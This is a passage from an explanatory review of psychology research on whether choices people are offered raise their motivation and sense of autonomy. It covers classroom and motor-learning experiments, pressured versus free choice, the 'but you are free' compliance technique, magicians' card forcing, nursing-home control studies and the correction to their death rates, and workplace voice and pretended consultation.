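The effect of choosing also depends on who would otherwise choose. In a 1999 experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, children made four choices irrelevant to learning, or someone else made them. Asian American children liked the task 1.42 standard deviations more when they chose than when an experimenter chose, but 1.07 standard deviations less than when they believed that someone important to them had chosen. White American children liked it more when they chose for themselves than when either of the others chose. This fits Deci and Ryan's point that people can wholeheartedly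 accept a decision that somebody else has made. It also means that letting people make a small choice doesn't always improve on a trusted person's decision.

### Homework and painting

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, often in a laboratory. Patall, Cooper and Wynn (2010), in *The Effectiveness and Relative Importance of Choice in the Classroom*, tested choice in ordinary lessons. Within each class, they randomly assigned students either to choose between homework options throughout a unit or to be given one, then swapped the groups for the next unit. When students could choose, they reported more intrinsic motivation to do homework, felt more competent at it and scored higher on the unit test. They also completed more of their homework, but this result was only a trend.

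Swapping the groups strengthens the design because each student experienced both arrangements. But students without a choice sat in the same room as classmates who had one, and probably knew about the difference. The options concerned the homework itself, so the study supports choices about work more than choices about decoration. The teachers or researchers still wrote the options, which did not include doing no homework.

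In a separate survey of the same students, Patall and colleagues found that students who saw their teachers as supporting autonomy were more motivated, and that their sense of being given choices could account for the whole relationship. By contrast, a 2002 study by Assor and colleagues found that students were more engaged when teachers explained why work was relevant and let them say they disliked it, while perceived choice made little difference. Both findings rest on students' impressions of their teachers, so neither shows how many decisions the students actually made.

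In *The effects of experimentally induced choice on elementary school children's intrinsic motivation* (2019), Waterschoot, Vansteenkiste and Soenens studied 126 Belgian children aged about 11. Each child picked a favourite from three painting activities. The teacher then let half the children do their favourite and told the other half to do one they had not picked. The children who got their choice reported more autonomy and competence and, through these, more intrinsic motivation and energy. Choosing did not make very indecisive children feel more competent. The effect of choice did not depend on how close children felt to their teacher.

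Unlike the meta-analysis, this experiment measured felt autonomy, but it compared children who chose and got their preferred activity with children whose stated wish was overruled. Waterschoot and colleagues say they picked the two most opposed conditions to make any effect as large as possible. The painting experiment is good evidence that children mind being overruled, which fits Perlmuter and Monty's findings with replaced words. It does not show how much children would gain from having a choice compared with being given a pleasant activity without being asked.

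### The colour of a golf ball

Researchers who study motor learning, the acquisition of physical skills, have run many yoked experiments on choice. In self-controlled practice, as they call it, learners decide something about their training, such as when to receive feedback on a throw, and each yoked partner gets feedback on the same schedule. A test at least a day later measures how much each has retained. Learners who choose when to get feedback might do better because they ask for it when they need it. To rule this out, Lewthwaite and colleagues (2015) offered choices that carried no useful information, including the colour of the golf balls people putted and which painting to hang on the wall. The choosers still learned more, by 1.07 standard deviations in a golf experiment with 24 people and by 1.00 in a balancing experiment with 30.

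Larger experiments with incidental choices found much less benefit. In the data that McKay and colleagues collected, one with 40 people found an effect of 0.08, and a preregistered one with 68 people found −0.14. Preregistering a study means publishing the analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a favourable result.

McKay and colleagues combined 52 results from self-controlled practice of all kinds, covering 2,061 people. Before correction for missing results, choosing improved later performance by an average of 0.44, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.56. But the 40 published results averaged 0.54, while the 12 unpublished ones, mostly from theses, averaged close to zero. A model that corrects for missing nonsignificant results estimated that such results were only 6% as likely to appear in the data as significant ones, and it cut the average benefit to 0.11.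 Two other corrections gave 0.05 and 0.04. Four preregistered experiments, three of them too recent for the main analysis, averaged 0.02, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.21.

The effect did not differ significantly between types of choice, such as golf-ball colours and feedback schedules. The average effect was so close to zero that there was little room for a difference. A typical experiment in the collection had 36 participants, but reliably detecting a benefit of 0.11 would take about 2,600.

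A reanalysis the following year reached a similar conclusion. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2023), in *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs has substantially exaggerated …*, combined 36 statistical models that make different assumptions about which results go unreported, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. They concluded that the benefit of self-controlled practice is small, uncertain and possibly nil. They also looked at experiments that raised learners' expectations of success, and estimated that studies in the two fields together had an average power of 6%, meaning a 6% chance of producing a significant result, compared with 5% if there were no effect.

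### How much to expect from a trivial choice

The motor-learning results concern skill a day later, not whether people wanted to continue, so they do not refute the effect of choice on motivation. The earlier meta-analysis by Patall and colleagues also found almost no effect on later learning, the outcome the two have in common. But the motor-learning results show that dozens of small yoked experiments can suggest a solid benefit when there is little or none. The research on choice and motivation has some of the same weaknesses. Its samples ranged from 19 to 186 people, and published effects were nearly twice the size of unpublished ones.

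Patall and colleagues corrected for missing studies with trim-and-fill, which fills gaps among the unfavourable results with estimated ones. This lowered the average effect on motivation to between 0.21 and 0.24. According to McKay and colleagues, the method tends to leave estimates too high when publication bias is present and the true effect is small, so the true effect may be even smaller. But the 18 unpublished samples in the motivation research still showed a benefit of 0.26, while the unpublished samples in motor learning showed none. So choosing probably makes people somewhat keener on a task, at least for an hour or so.

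The evidence on trivial choices is weaker. It comes from eight samples of 34 to 60 people, only one of them unpublished, and in most of them people made a series of choices. Trivial choices probably increase enjoyment slightly, but there is only weak support for the claim that they motivate people more than meaningful ones, and no good evidence that they help people learn.

A trivial choice has an advantage over the false promises in the shock experiment because it need not deceive anyone. A child who picks an icon can see that it changes the picture but not the sums. She might feel differently if she learned that the designer offered the choice to get her to do more sums, but these studies did not test that.

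## Telling people the choice is theirs while steering it

Psychologists have sometimes told people that a decision was entirely theirs and then asked them to make it in a particular way. Roy Baumeister and colleagues did this in a 1998 experiment on ego depletion, the disputed theory that choosing and self-control use up mental energy. They asked one group of students to make a speech for or against a rise in tuition fees. They said the choice of side was up to the students, but added that one side already had enough speakers, so taking the other would help the study a great deal. Everyone in this group agreed. The experimenters assigned a second group a side and didn't mention a speech to a third.

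Before any speeches, the students attempted an impossible task, tracing a geometric figure without lifting the pencil or retracing a line. Those who had supposedly chosen their side gave up sooner and made fewer attempts than the others, whichever side they had agreed to argue. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that making a meaningful personal choice is depleting.

This conclusion was a problem for self-determination theory, which holds that acting autonomously does not drain people. It also seemed at odds with Zuckerman's experiment, in which people who chose their puzzles worked on them for longer. Moller, Deci and Ryan (2006), in *Choice and Ego-Depletion*, replied that Baumeister's students had made a "controlled choice", because the experimenter had pressed them towards one option. In an "autonomous choice", nobody favours an option. They thought the unanimous agreement showed that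 the students had probably felt compelled. But students who didn't much mind which speech they gave might all have agreed gladly, so we can infer little about how they felt from the agreement alone.

### Pressured and unpressured choices compared

Moller and colleagues ran three experiments to compare the two kinds of choice. In Experiment 1, 37 students prepared to record a speech on whether high schools should teach psychology. Twelve picked a side without pressure, thirteen heard Baumeister's script, and twelve had no choice. The experimenter steered or assigned students in the last two groups to the side that an earlier student had freely picked (a yoked design). All of the students then worked on an impossible tracing puzzle for up to 30 minutes.

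The 25 students in Experiment 2 decided whether they would later watch a film or listen to music, and whether they would write or talk about it. Some decided freely, and the experimenter pressed the others to choose what the previous student had chosen. The students then looked for differences between two pages of letters and symbols while holding one hand in the air, and could stop by lowering it. The 33 students in Experiment 3 made the same decisions and then crossed out certain letters in a statistics text while holding down a computer's space bar.

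| Experiment and measure | Unpressured choice | No choice | Pressured choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, time on the puzzle | 24.0 minutes | 21.3 minutes | 14.9 minutes |
| Experiment 1, attempts | 46.8 | 35.0 | 19.2 |
| Experiment 2, time on the task | 9.1 minutes | not tested | 5.3 minutes |
| Experiment 2, score | 27.8 | not tested | 15.3 |
| Experiment 3, time on the task | 14.6 minutes | not tested | 11.4 minutes |
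| Experiment 3, score | 210.3 | not tested | 153.5 |

Students who had chosen without pressure did significantly better than the pressured students on every measure. The paper's test results imply that the figures it labels standard deviations are standard errors. If so, the differences in time were each about one standard deviation.

The comparison with having no choice is less clear. In Experiment 1, the no-choice group fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either, although its difference from the pressured group approached significance (p < .09). The experiments therefore support a difference between pressured and unpressured choice, but they don't show that choosing freely gave people more energy than having no choice.

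### How free the pressured students felt

Experiment 3 was the only one in which Moller and colleagues asked students how self-determined their earlier decisions had felt. The students rated nine statements from 1 to 7, so totals could range from 9 to 63. The unpressured group averaged 50.20 and the pressured group 41.53, a significant difference.

Self-determination researchers can fairly cite this as evidence that their concept of autonomy excludes merely nominal choice. Both groups had the same options, and the experimenter told both that the decision was theirs. Judged only by the number of options, the two situations were equally free, but the students' ratings differed between them. Moller and colleagues conclude that having several options is not enough to experience autonomy.

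The pressured students did not feel entirely controlled, however. They averaged about 4.6 per statement, above the midpoint of the scale. Moller and colleagues adapted the statements from Reeve, Nix and Hamm, who had found perceived choice to be a poor marker of self-determination. The total includes perceived choice, so it doesn't show whether the pressure affected students' willingness or only their sense of having options.

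Experiment 3 also had no group without a choice, so it can't show whether a pressured choice feels freer than an order. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison in a much larger project, with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. Experimenters asked many of them to write arguments for a policy most students disliked, usually higher tuition fees. They simply told some of these students to begin. They told others that taking part was voluntary and "completely up to you", and had them sign a form saying they would get any promised payment or course credit whether or not they wrote.

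Students who were told that writing the essay was up to them rated their freedom to decline at 6.50 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 4.44 for those who were just told to begin. Students in both groups could refuse to write the essay and still continue with the study, so the wording changed how free they felt without changing what they could do. The higher rating was also more accurate, because those students had been told about an option that both groups had. A false assurance might also raise ratings, but this study did not test one.

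The ratings in Moller and colleagues' third experiment have a similar limit. Students in the pressured group could choose something else, and three of the eighteen did. Moller and colleagues left those three out of the main analysis, but the differences in time and score remained significant with them included. The sessions ended with questionnaires and a debriefing, so apparently nobody in either group went on to the film or music they had chosen. If so, neither group's decision affected what they later did. The students' ratings reflected the pressure they had heard, but couldn't reflect the choice's lack of effect because they didn't know about it.

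### Did feeling pressured make them do worse?

Moller and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis to test whether pressure lowered students' performance by making them feel less self-determined. On the letter task, controlling for felt self-determination reduced the standardised effect of pressure on the score from .46 to .27, which was no longer significant. They found no such mediation for how long students persisted. They suggest that time is a poorer measure of engagement, since a student can hold down a space bar while daydreaming.

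The evidence for mediation is weaker than Moller and colleagues suggest. They report a test statistic of 2.27 for the path from pressure through felt self-determination to the score, but calculating it from their results for the two steps in that path gives about 1.77, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Students also rated their earlier decisions after the letter task. A student who found the task tedious and gave up early might then have seen the whole session, including the decisions, as imposed on her.

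### When ego depletion fails to replicate

Moller and colleagues treated giving up early and scoring poorly as signs that people had run short of mental energy. Later research has cast doubt on this. A replication across 23 laboratories, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* by Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), found almost no effect. Baumeister and the psychologist Kathleen Vohs questioned its choice of task. According to Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, researchers had used that task less than earlier ones, but Baumeister and Vohs probably wouldn't have objected if the results had been positive.

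Vohs then led her own project, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs et al., 2021), which tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found a nonsignificant effect of 0.06 standard deviations. In the main analysis, the data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was about as large as the researchers had expected. In another analysis, the data were about equally likely either way, so the project does not rule out a very small effect.

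Published results had made the theory look much stronger. Replication Index's *Is Ego-Depletion Resistant to Replication Failures?* (2022) reports that 69% of the published results it examined were significant, although the strength of the evidence suggested only about 13% should have been. The large replications used self-control tasks to tire people, so they did not directly test whether a pressured choice makes people give up sooner. But they are a good reason to distrust differences of a standard deviation in experiments with 25 to 37 people.

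Even if those differences are real, they may have nothing to do with energy. A student who has just done the experimenter a favour may feel she has helped enough and so try less hard on the next task. Moller and colleagues found no difference in mood or in interest in the task, but they had too few participants to rule out a modest one.

The replications don't undermine the finding that pressured students felt less self-determined, since people can notice pressure without being tired by it. Vaidis and colleagues also found a change in feeling without the predicted effect. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse are more likely to bring their opinions into line with what they write. Students told that the essay was up to them did feel freer, but they ended up no more favourable to the policy than those told to begin.

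The rating itself still comes from one analysis of 30 people, but research on psychological reactance, the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom, gives it some support. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that messages with more freedom-threatening language produced more anger (r = .21) and more reactance (r = .20). The effects are modest, and anger is not the same as a lack of autonomy, but they make it more plausible that people mind pressure when they notice it.

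### "But you are free to refuse"

Fundraisers and others can use a reminder of freedom to get what they want from people. In the "but you are free" technique, the requester adds that the other person is free to accept or refuse. In the original experiment, which Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual published in 2000, a stranger in France asked passers-by for change for the bus. About 10% gave him some when he simply asked, compared with 47.5% when he added the reminder.

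In a 2013 meta-analysis, Christopher Carpenter combined 42 studies of the technique, covering more than 22,000 people. He found that the reminder roughly doubled the chance of a yes, according to PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*. The studies may not be reliable enough to support that figure. In *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), including Pascual, ran a preregistered meta-analysis of 52 experiments with 19,528 people. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, but only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and these averaged 0.11, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.40. Fillon and colleagues also estimated that experiments like these would produce a significant result only 6% of the time, close to the 5% expected if the phrase had no effect.

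Like Baumeister's script, the technique combines a request for a particular answer with a reminder that the decision belongs to the other person. Moller and colleagues regard this combination as pressure, but the reminder might also relieve pressure, so that people agree more willingly. Compliance rates can't settle the matter because they count a reluctant yes the same as a glad one, and neither meta-analysis covers how free people felt.

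In *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* (Schlund, Sommers and Bohns, 2024), an experimenter asked students to unlock their phones and hand them over so that she could take them out of the room. In earlier studies with this request, most people agreed but said they would rather not have, and telling them that they could refuse without penalty did not make them feel freer to do so. Schlund and colleagues thought people might know that they can refuse but not know how to do it politely.

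They therefore compared a reminder of the right to refuse with a version that supplied words for refusing, such as "I'd rather not". Each time, students rated from 1 to 7 how easy, comfortable and free refusing felt, or would have felt.

| Study | What the experimenter offered | Felt freedom to refuse | Handed over the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (174 people) | The right to refuse | 4.25 | 80% |
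| Study 1 (174 people) | Words for refusing | 4.71 | 70% |
| Study 2 (323 people) | The right to refuse | 4.51 | 83% |
| Study 2 (323 people) | Words for refusing | 4.83 | 78% |

The words made people feel somewhat freer in both studies. The differences in compliance were not significant, though the studies were too small to rule out an effect. Schlund and colleagues point out that organisations, such as a charity that wants to ask for donations without pressure, may like a method that makes people feel freer without reducing how often they agree. A less scrupulous organisation could use the same method to make an intrusive request feel more voluntary and still get nearly as many people to agree.

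In Vaidis and colleagues' study, telling students that the essay was up to them greatly increased how free they felt. This result may differ from those of the earlier phone studies because the comparison group had simply been told to begin, and telling people they may decline changes an instruction into a request. Someone asked for a phone by a stranger already knows it is a request, so being told that they can refuse may add little. The reminder may matter most to people who would otherwise think they had no choice.

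### Steering that people do not notice

The pressured students in Moller and colleagues' research knew which option the experimenter wanted because the experimenter had told them. Stage magicians steer people more discreetly, using a technique called forcing to get a spectator to take a particular card while she believes she picked it freely.

Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?*, had a professional magician try two ways of forcing a card on 31 people in a shopping mall. In one, he flicked through the deck and let the intended card show slightly longer than the rest. In the other, he held out the deck and timed his movements so that the intended card reached the person's fingers just as they went to take one. The first method worked on 14 people and the second on 17, far more than the one in 52 expected by chance. On a scale from 0 (free)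 to 1 (forced), people's ratings averaged 0.14 when they had taken the intended card and 0.11 when they hadn't, not a significant difference. The magician had told them beforehand that they would be rating whether he had manipulated them, so they had reason to be suspicious.

In a laboratory version with 20 people, Shalom and colleagues measured how long each card was visible. Cards visible for 120 to 200 milliseconds became much more likely to be chosen, with no change in how forced the choice felt. Beyond 200 milliseconds, the influence grew stronger, but people began to report it and felt less free.

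The position of a card can steer people's choices. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) laid four cards face down in a row in front of 100 people. Fifty-five percent took the third card from the left, which is easy to reach with the right hand, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They felt as free as the people who took another card. Among choices made with the right hand, position had less influence when the experimenter asked people to "choose a card" before pushing it forward than when she just asked them to push one. Mentioning the choice didn't make people feel any freer.

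Few people care which face-down card they take, and they might examine their reasons more closely when choosing a job or a medical treatment. Small samples can also miss small differences in ratings. Still, the card experiments make it unsafe to extend Moller and colleagues' finding to all steering. Pressure that people notice probably lowers felt autonomy, but Moller and colleagues did not test hidden influence. In the card experiments, hidden influence changed what people chose with little or no change in how free they felt.

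Whether such choices count as autonomous depends on which of the theory's own definitions is used. Moller and colleagues write that autonomy "is defined by the phenomenological experience of an internal perceived locus of causality", or by a person's endorsement of the action. If the experience is enough, a spectator who takes a forced card and feels free has chosen autonomously. *Self-Regulation and the Problem of Human Autonomy*, published the same year, sets a test of reflective endorsement, which the feeling alone does not meet. To apply that test, the researchers would have had to explain the forcing and then ask the spectators again. In the card experiments, everyone who rated how the choice felt did so without yet knowing how the trick worked.

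## Nursing homes and workplaces that grant a say and keep the decision

Employees and nursing home residents may live with other people's decisions for years, so they have more reason to care how much their own choices count, and more time to find out, than people picking a card for a magician do.

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran the best-known experiment on choice in an institution, reported in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that many nursing home residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide, and that more choice might reverse some of the damage. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, they picked two floors with similar residents in a home in Hamden, Connecticut, and randomly assigned a treatment to each.

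The home's administrator then held a meeting on each floor. The administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves, and that they should decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time, and tell the staff what they wanted changed. Each resident could accept or decline a small plant, choose which one to have, and look after it as they liked. The home would show a film on Thursday and again on Friday, and they could go on either night or not at all.

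On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents. A nurse handed each resident a plant, which the nurses would water. These residents would see the film too, but the staff would tell them later which night to come.

The fourth-floor residents had real outcome control over a few small things, such as how much water a plant got. Management kept most of the control over the options, since it chose the plants, the film and the two nights. The administrator offered residents no decisions about medical care or staffing. Residents on both floors had some of the freedoms mentioned in the talk, such as visiting people elsewhere in the building. The treatment therefore combined some new choices with encouragement to use existing ones, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

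Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents were more alert and active than those on the second floor and had a greater sense of well-being. By Langer and Rodin's overall count, 93% of the fourth-floor residents had improved, compared with 21% on the second floor. Ten people from the fourth floor entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, and only one from the second floor did. Happiness changed less. According to the World Database of Happiness, the average rating rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second, based on 45 residents, about half of those in the study.

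Part of the gap came from residents on the second floor getting worse. Being told that the nurses would water their plants may have discouraged residents who could easily have done it themselves, and there was no floor without a meeting to show how residents would have fared otherwise. With only one floor per treatment, a change of nurse or a quarrel among neighbours could also have affected one group and not the other.

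### The correction to the death rates

Rodin and Langer published an 18-month follow-up in 1977. Nurses rated the remaining fourth-floor residents as more active and sociable than those from the second floor, but these ratings covered only 26 people. The death rates attracted more attention. Seven of the 47 fourth-floor residents had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor (30%).

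Rodin and Langer made an error in testing this difference, and the journal published a correction in 1978. In a message to other psychology teachers, Christopher Green (2014) reported that the correction lowered the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.74 and put the p-value at .0818. If the treatment had no effect on survival, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. Green also ran a more common test on the same numbers, and its result was not significant either.

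Even after the correction, the treatment may have affected survival. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the numbers of deaths, runs from a death rate about 2 percentage points higher on the fourth floor to one about 32 points lower. The interval should be wider still, because the calculation treats the residents as independent of one another. People on the same floor share nurses and catch the same infections, so a single flu outbreak could have produced much of the difference.

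Another psychologist in the same discussion, Stuart McKelvie, reread both papers and found no serious errors in their methods. He noted that the raters did not know which treatment residents had received. He also pointed out that Rodin and Langer were surprised by the death rates and acknowledged that they did not know everything about the patients.

The correction itself called for "a more cautious interpretation of the mortality findings", as McKnight's reported in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* The psychologist James Coyne had counted 848 citations of the plant study but only six of the correction. Harvard Magazine's *the mindfulness chronicles* (2010) still said the plants and choices had lengthened lives, and a photo caption in a Macmillan textbook links residents' control over their daily activities with lower death rates. Neither passage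 mentions the correction. The improvement after three weeks has better support than the claim about survival, though both come from a comparison of two floors.

### Visits that residents could schedule

Richard Schulz, in *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976), tested control over a pleasant event, a visit from a student. He randomly assigned 40 people in a retirement home to four groups of ten. Residents in one group decided how often the student came and how long each visit lasted. Those in a second group knew the schedule in advance but could not change it. The third group had unannounced visits, and the fourth had none.

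Schulz used a yoked design, matching the frequency and length of visits across the three visited groups. After about two months, the residents who set the schedule were healthier, more active and in better spirits than those who had unannounced visits or none. But the residents who only knew the schedule did about as well as those who set it, so being able to look forward to a visit may have been enough to produce the benefit. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest additional benefit of control.

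The two treatments in Langer and Rodin's nursing home experiment also differed in predictability. A fourth-floor resident who picked Thursday for the film knew when she would see it, while a second-floor resident had to wait for the staff to tell her. Some of the apparent benefit of choosing may have come from knowing what was going to happen, which a home can provide without giving up any decisions.

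The visits stopped when the study ended. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported in *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (1978) that none of the groups had benefited in the long run. Over the next few years, the residents who had gained most, those who had set or known the schedule, declined steeply in health and zest for life.

Schulz and Hanusa attributed the difference between their results and Rodin and Langer's follow-up to what each treatment had taught people about the source of their control. The administrator in Hamden had told residents that they were capable of running their own lives, a belief they could keep after the researchers left. Schulz's residents had control only through a student visitor. When the student stopped coming, they lost the visits and any reason to think they could bring them about.

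A simpler explanation is that nobody in Hamden took the choices away. Residents kept their plants, and the administrator had no need to cancel anything else the talk had promised. Schulz's residents had outcome control over the timing of visits but no say in the decision that mattered most to them in the end, which was whether the programme continued.

However, the decline is not clear evidence that losing control does harm, because residents who had known when visits would happen but had never controlled them declined too. They may have missed a reliable visitor. To isolate the effect of withdrawing control, a researcher would have to continue the visits but let the students take over the schedule. Schulz and Hanusa's results are better evidence that an institution can leave people worse off by giving them something good and then ending it, whether or not they controlled it.

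In more than half of the 41 studies reviewed in *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents*, residents considered it essential to do things for themselves and have a say in decisions. They wanted to decide when to get up and go to bed, what to wear, what and when to eat, and who shared their room. These decisions affect staff rotas and kitchen hours, so they are harder for a home to hand over than plants or a choice of film night.

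*The distinctiveness of human aging II* describes an American care home that let residents decide things like when to get up and have breakfast. The paper also cites a study in which adverse health events fell after changes to the building and the routine made life more like living at home. The drop is encouraging, but several things changed at once, so it can't be attributed to residents' control alone.

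### Commenting on a goal that is already fixed

Employers often ask for employees' views on decisions that managers will make. Researchers call this opportunity "voice" and study it as part of procedural justice, the fairness of the process behind a decision rather than of its result. One explanation for its appeal is that people hope speaking up will get them a better result. Another is that being heard shows them they count, whatever the result.

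Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated these explanations in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They had undergraduates work towards a goal that the experimenter set. Some students could comment before the experimenter settled on the goal, others only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest not at all. The students then rated how fair the procedure was and how much control they had.

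Students who commented beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, followed by those who commented afterwards and then those who couldn't comment at all. Ratings of control accounted for some, but not all, of the benefit of having a say.

The students who spoke after the goal was set are the important group for separating felt autonomy from actual control, because they could not have changed the goal. If they still found the procedure fairer, they must have valued something about being heard other than its effect on this decision. Students who spoke beforehand may have influenced the goal, or may reasonably have thought so, and their higher ratings could reflect that. The gap between the two groups suggests that influence, or the hope of it, also matters.

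The finding that perceived control explains only part of the benefit is less secure, because a few ratings measure a person's sense of control imperfectly and a better measure might have explained more. Students may also have hoped that commenting on this goal would make the experimenter kinder about the next one. But that hope is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, since they knew the goal they were about to work on would stay the same.

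People may not need to speak to feel that a procedure is fair. *Action or opportunity* describes an experiment with 100 undergraduates that varied whether they had an opportunity to speak and how much difference speaking could make. Having the opportunity predicted how fair they found the procedure, but actually speaking did not. On this evidence, an employer could gain goodwill by providing a suggestion box, even if nobody uses it.

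In the same experiment, students were more likely to speak if they thought it would make a difference, which is one reason the box might stay empty. A manager may therefore hear no objections because people have concluded that objecting is pointless, and high fairness ratings would not reveal this.

An actual share in the decision can still make a procedure seem fairer. In *The effects of participation and feedback favorability on perceptions of fairness*, five-person groups solved problems under four arrangements, ranging from no control over how the group reached decisions to control over both the discussion and the decision. When groups heard that they had done well, sharing in the decision tended to increase perceived fairness. This benefit depended on the favorable feedback, so the study does not show that people always want the final say.

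The value of a say also varies between countries. Brockner and colleagues (2001) found that having little say reduced people's commitment to their organisation more in countries where people expect power to be fairly equal, such as the United States and Germany, than in countries where they more readily accept large differences in power, such as China and Mexico. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's students were American, so a chance to comment after a decision might matter less in some other countries.

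### Managers who have already decided

The experimenter in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's study was candid that late comments could not change the goal. People who run real consultations are often less candid. A manager who has already chosen a new shift pattern may invite views on it for a fortnight, thank everyone and then announce the pattern. Employees who believe the decision is still open benefit from hoping to influence it as well as from being heard.

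This benefit can reverse when nothing changes. In a 1977 experiment by Robert Folger, participants worked for pay that a supposed manager divided unfairly, and some of them could tell the manager what they thought of the division. If the unfair pay continued, speaking up could leave people more dissatisfied than having no say. Psychologists call this the frustration effect. A worker who complains and still gets the same amount knows the manager heard her and did nothing, while one who was never asked can blame the rules for her low pay.

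People in both experiments spoke without getting what they wanted, but their situations differed. The students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment commented once on a single goal and had no reason to expect a change. Folger's participants spoke to someone who could have paid them more and who kept underpaying them. These differences explain why the two results seem to conflict. People are therefore more likely to welcome a chance to comment without influence when they know its limits and have no continuing grievance.

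Whether people think anyone is listening also matters. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts. In a 1987 paper, he reported that having a say could improve their view of the procedure even when they had little influence on the decision, but only if they believed that the authority had considered what they said. If so, people may still find it worthwhile to comment on a decision they plainly cannot change, as long as the listener seems to take them seriously.

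In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (2012), Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel use the term "pseudo voice" for when a manager invites comments but doesn't intend to consider them. They surveyed employees about their opportunities to speak and whether they thought their managers meant to take any notice. Employees who suspected that the invitation was a pretence spoke up less, and speaking up less was associated with more conflict in their work groups.

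De Vries and colleagues measured what employees believed about their managers, not what the managers intended, so a reputation for ignoring people would do damage even if the manager listened carefully, and a convincing pretense of listening would do none. The survey also can't establish that suspicion came first, because people in a quarrelsome group may stop speaking at meetings and come to distrust the manager who runs the meetings.

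The survey nevertheless shows a weakness in pretended consultation that a single laboratory session would miss. Employees can compare what they said with what the manager did, and ask colleagues whether anyone's suggestion has ever changed anything. The men in the shock experiment each had one session to test what they had been told, whereas employees may get another chance each time the manager consults them. Once they conclude that the consultations are empty, they may also disbelieve a real one.

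A manager who has already decided can avoid this risk by saying so and asking for comments anyway. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's results suggest that employees will find this somewhat fairer than not being asked. They will probably like it less at first than a consultation they believe is open, but they won't discover later that they were deceived.

### Fairness, health and felt autonomy

None of these experiments and surveys measured felt autonomy.

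| Study | What people could do | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and Rodin | Care for a plant, choose a film night, arrange their rooms | Happiness, alertness, activity and perceived control |
| Rodin and Langer's follow-up | The same | Nurses' ratings, health and deaths |
| Schulz, with Schulz and Hanusa's follow-up | Set the schedule of visits | Health, activity and psychological state |
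| Lind, Kanfer and Earley | Comment on a goal before or after someone else set it | Fairness and perceived control |
| Folger | Comment on how a manager divided pay | Satisfaction and fairness |
| De Vries and colleagues | Comment at work | Suspicion of managers, speaking up and conflict |

Among the nursing home studies, Langer and Rodin came closest to measuring felt autonomy, because they asked residents how much control they had over their lives. The answers showed no clear difference between the two floors, and a fifth of the residents said they did not understand what the researchers meant by control. The residents may have become happier and more active because they felt freer, but they may equally have enjoyed looking after a plant or responded to the administrator's confidence in them.

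Fairness is also a poor substitute for felt autonomy. An employee may think her manager chose the new shifts by a fair procedure and still work them only because she needs the job. Another may think the procedure was very unfair but work the shifts gladly because he likes them.

Later researchers have asked residents more directly about how much choice they had. In *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, 14 residents heard a message much like the one on Langer and Rodin's fourth floor and got actual opportunities to exercise control, while another 14 heard that the home was committed to caring for them. The first group reported having had more choice. Because they got real opportunities along with the message, the study can't show whether the message alone would have led them to report this.

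Andresen and Puggaard (2008), in *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, set out to measure perceived autonomy. They recruited 55 residents of nine homes, who all needed help with at least one everyday personal task, and planned programmes around the activities each resident considered most important. Residents rated their autonomy at the start and were due to rate it again after 12 and 24 weeks. This design is much closer to self-determination theory than a count of deaths or a rating of fairness, and starts from what residents want rather than a list management has drawn up. However, the ratings could not show whether a resident who felt autonomous knew which decisions the staff had kept.

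## Default nudges and how free people feel

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Some employers enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they object, and some countries register adults as organ donors unless they refuse. Defaults are a common kind of nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the incentives.

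A default leaves people with outcome control, since they can tick a different box and get a different result. But it affects their control over the options, because someone else decides which box starts out ticked. Van Gestel, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *Motivated by Default*, cite a meta-analysis in which defaults shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average. People may keep a preselected option because switching takes effort, because giving it up feels like a loss, or because they take it as a recommendation.

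The philosopher Luc Bovens and others worry that nudges undermine autonomy by influencing people in ways they do not notice and might not accept. This worry concerns actual control and reflective endorsement. Psychologists have mostly tested a narrower claim, that a default makes people feel less free.

### What people expect to feel

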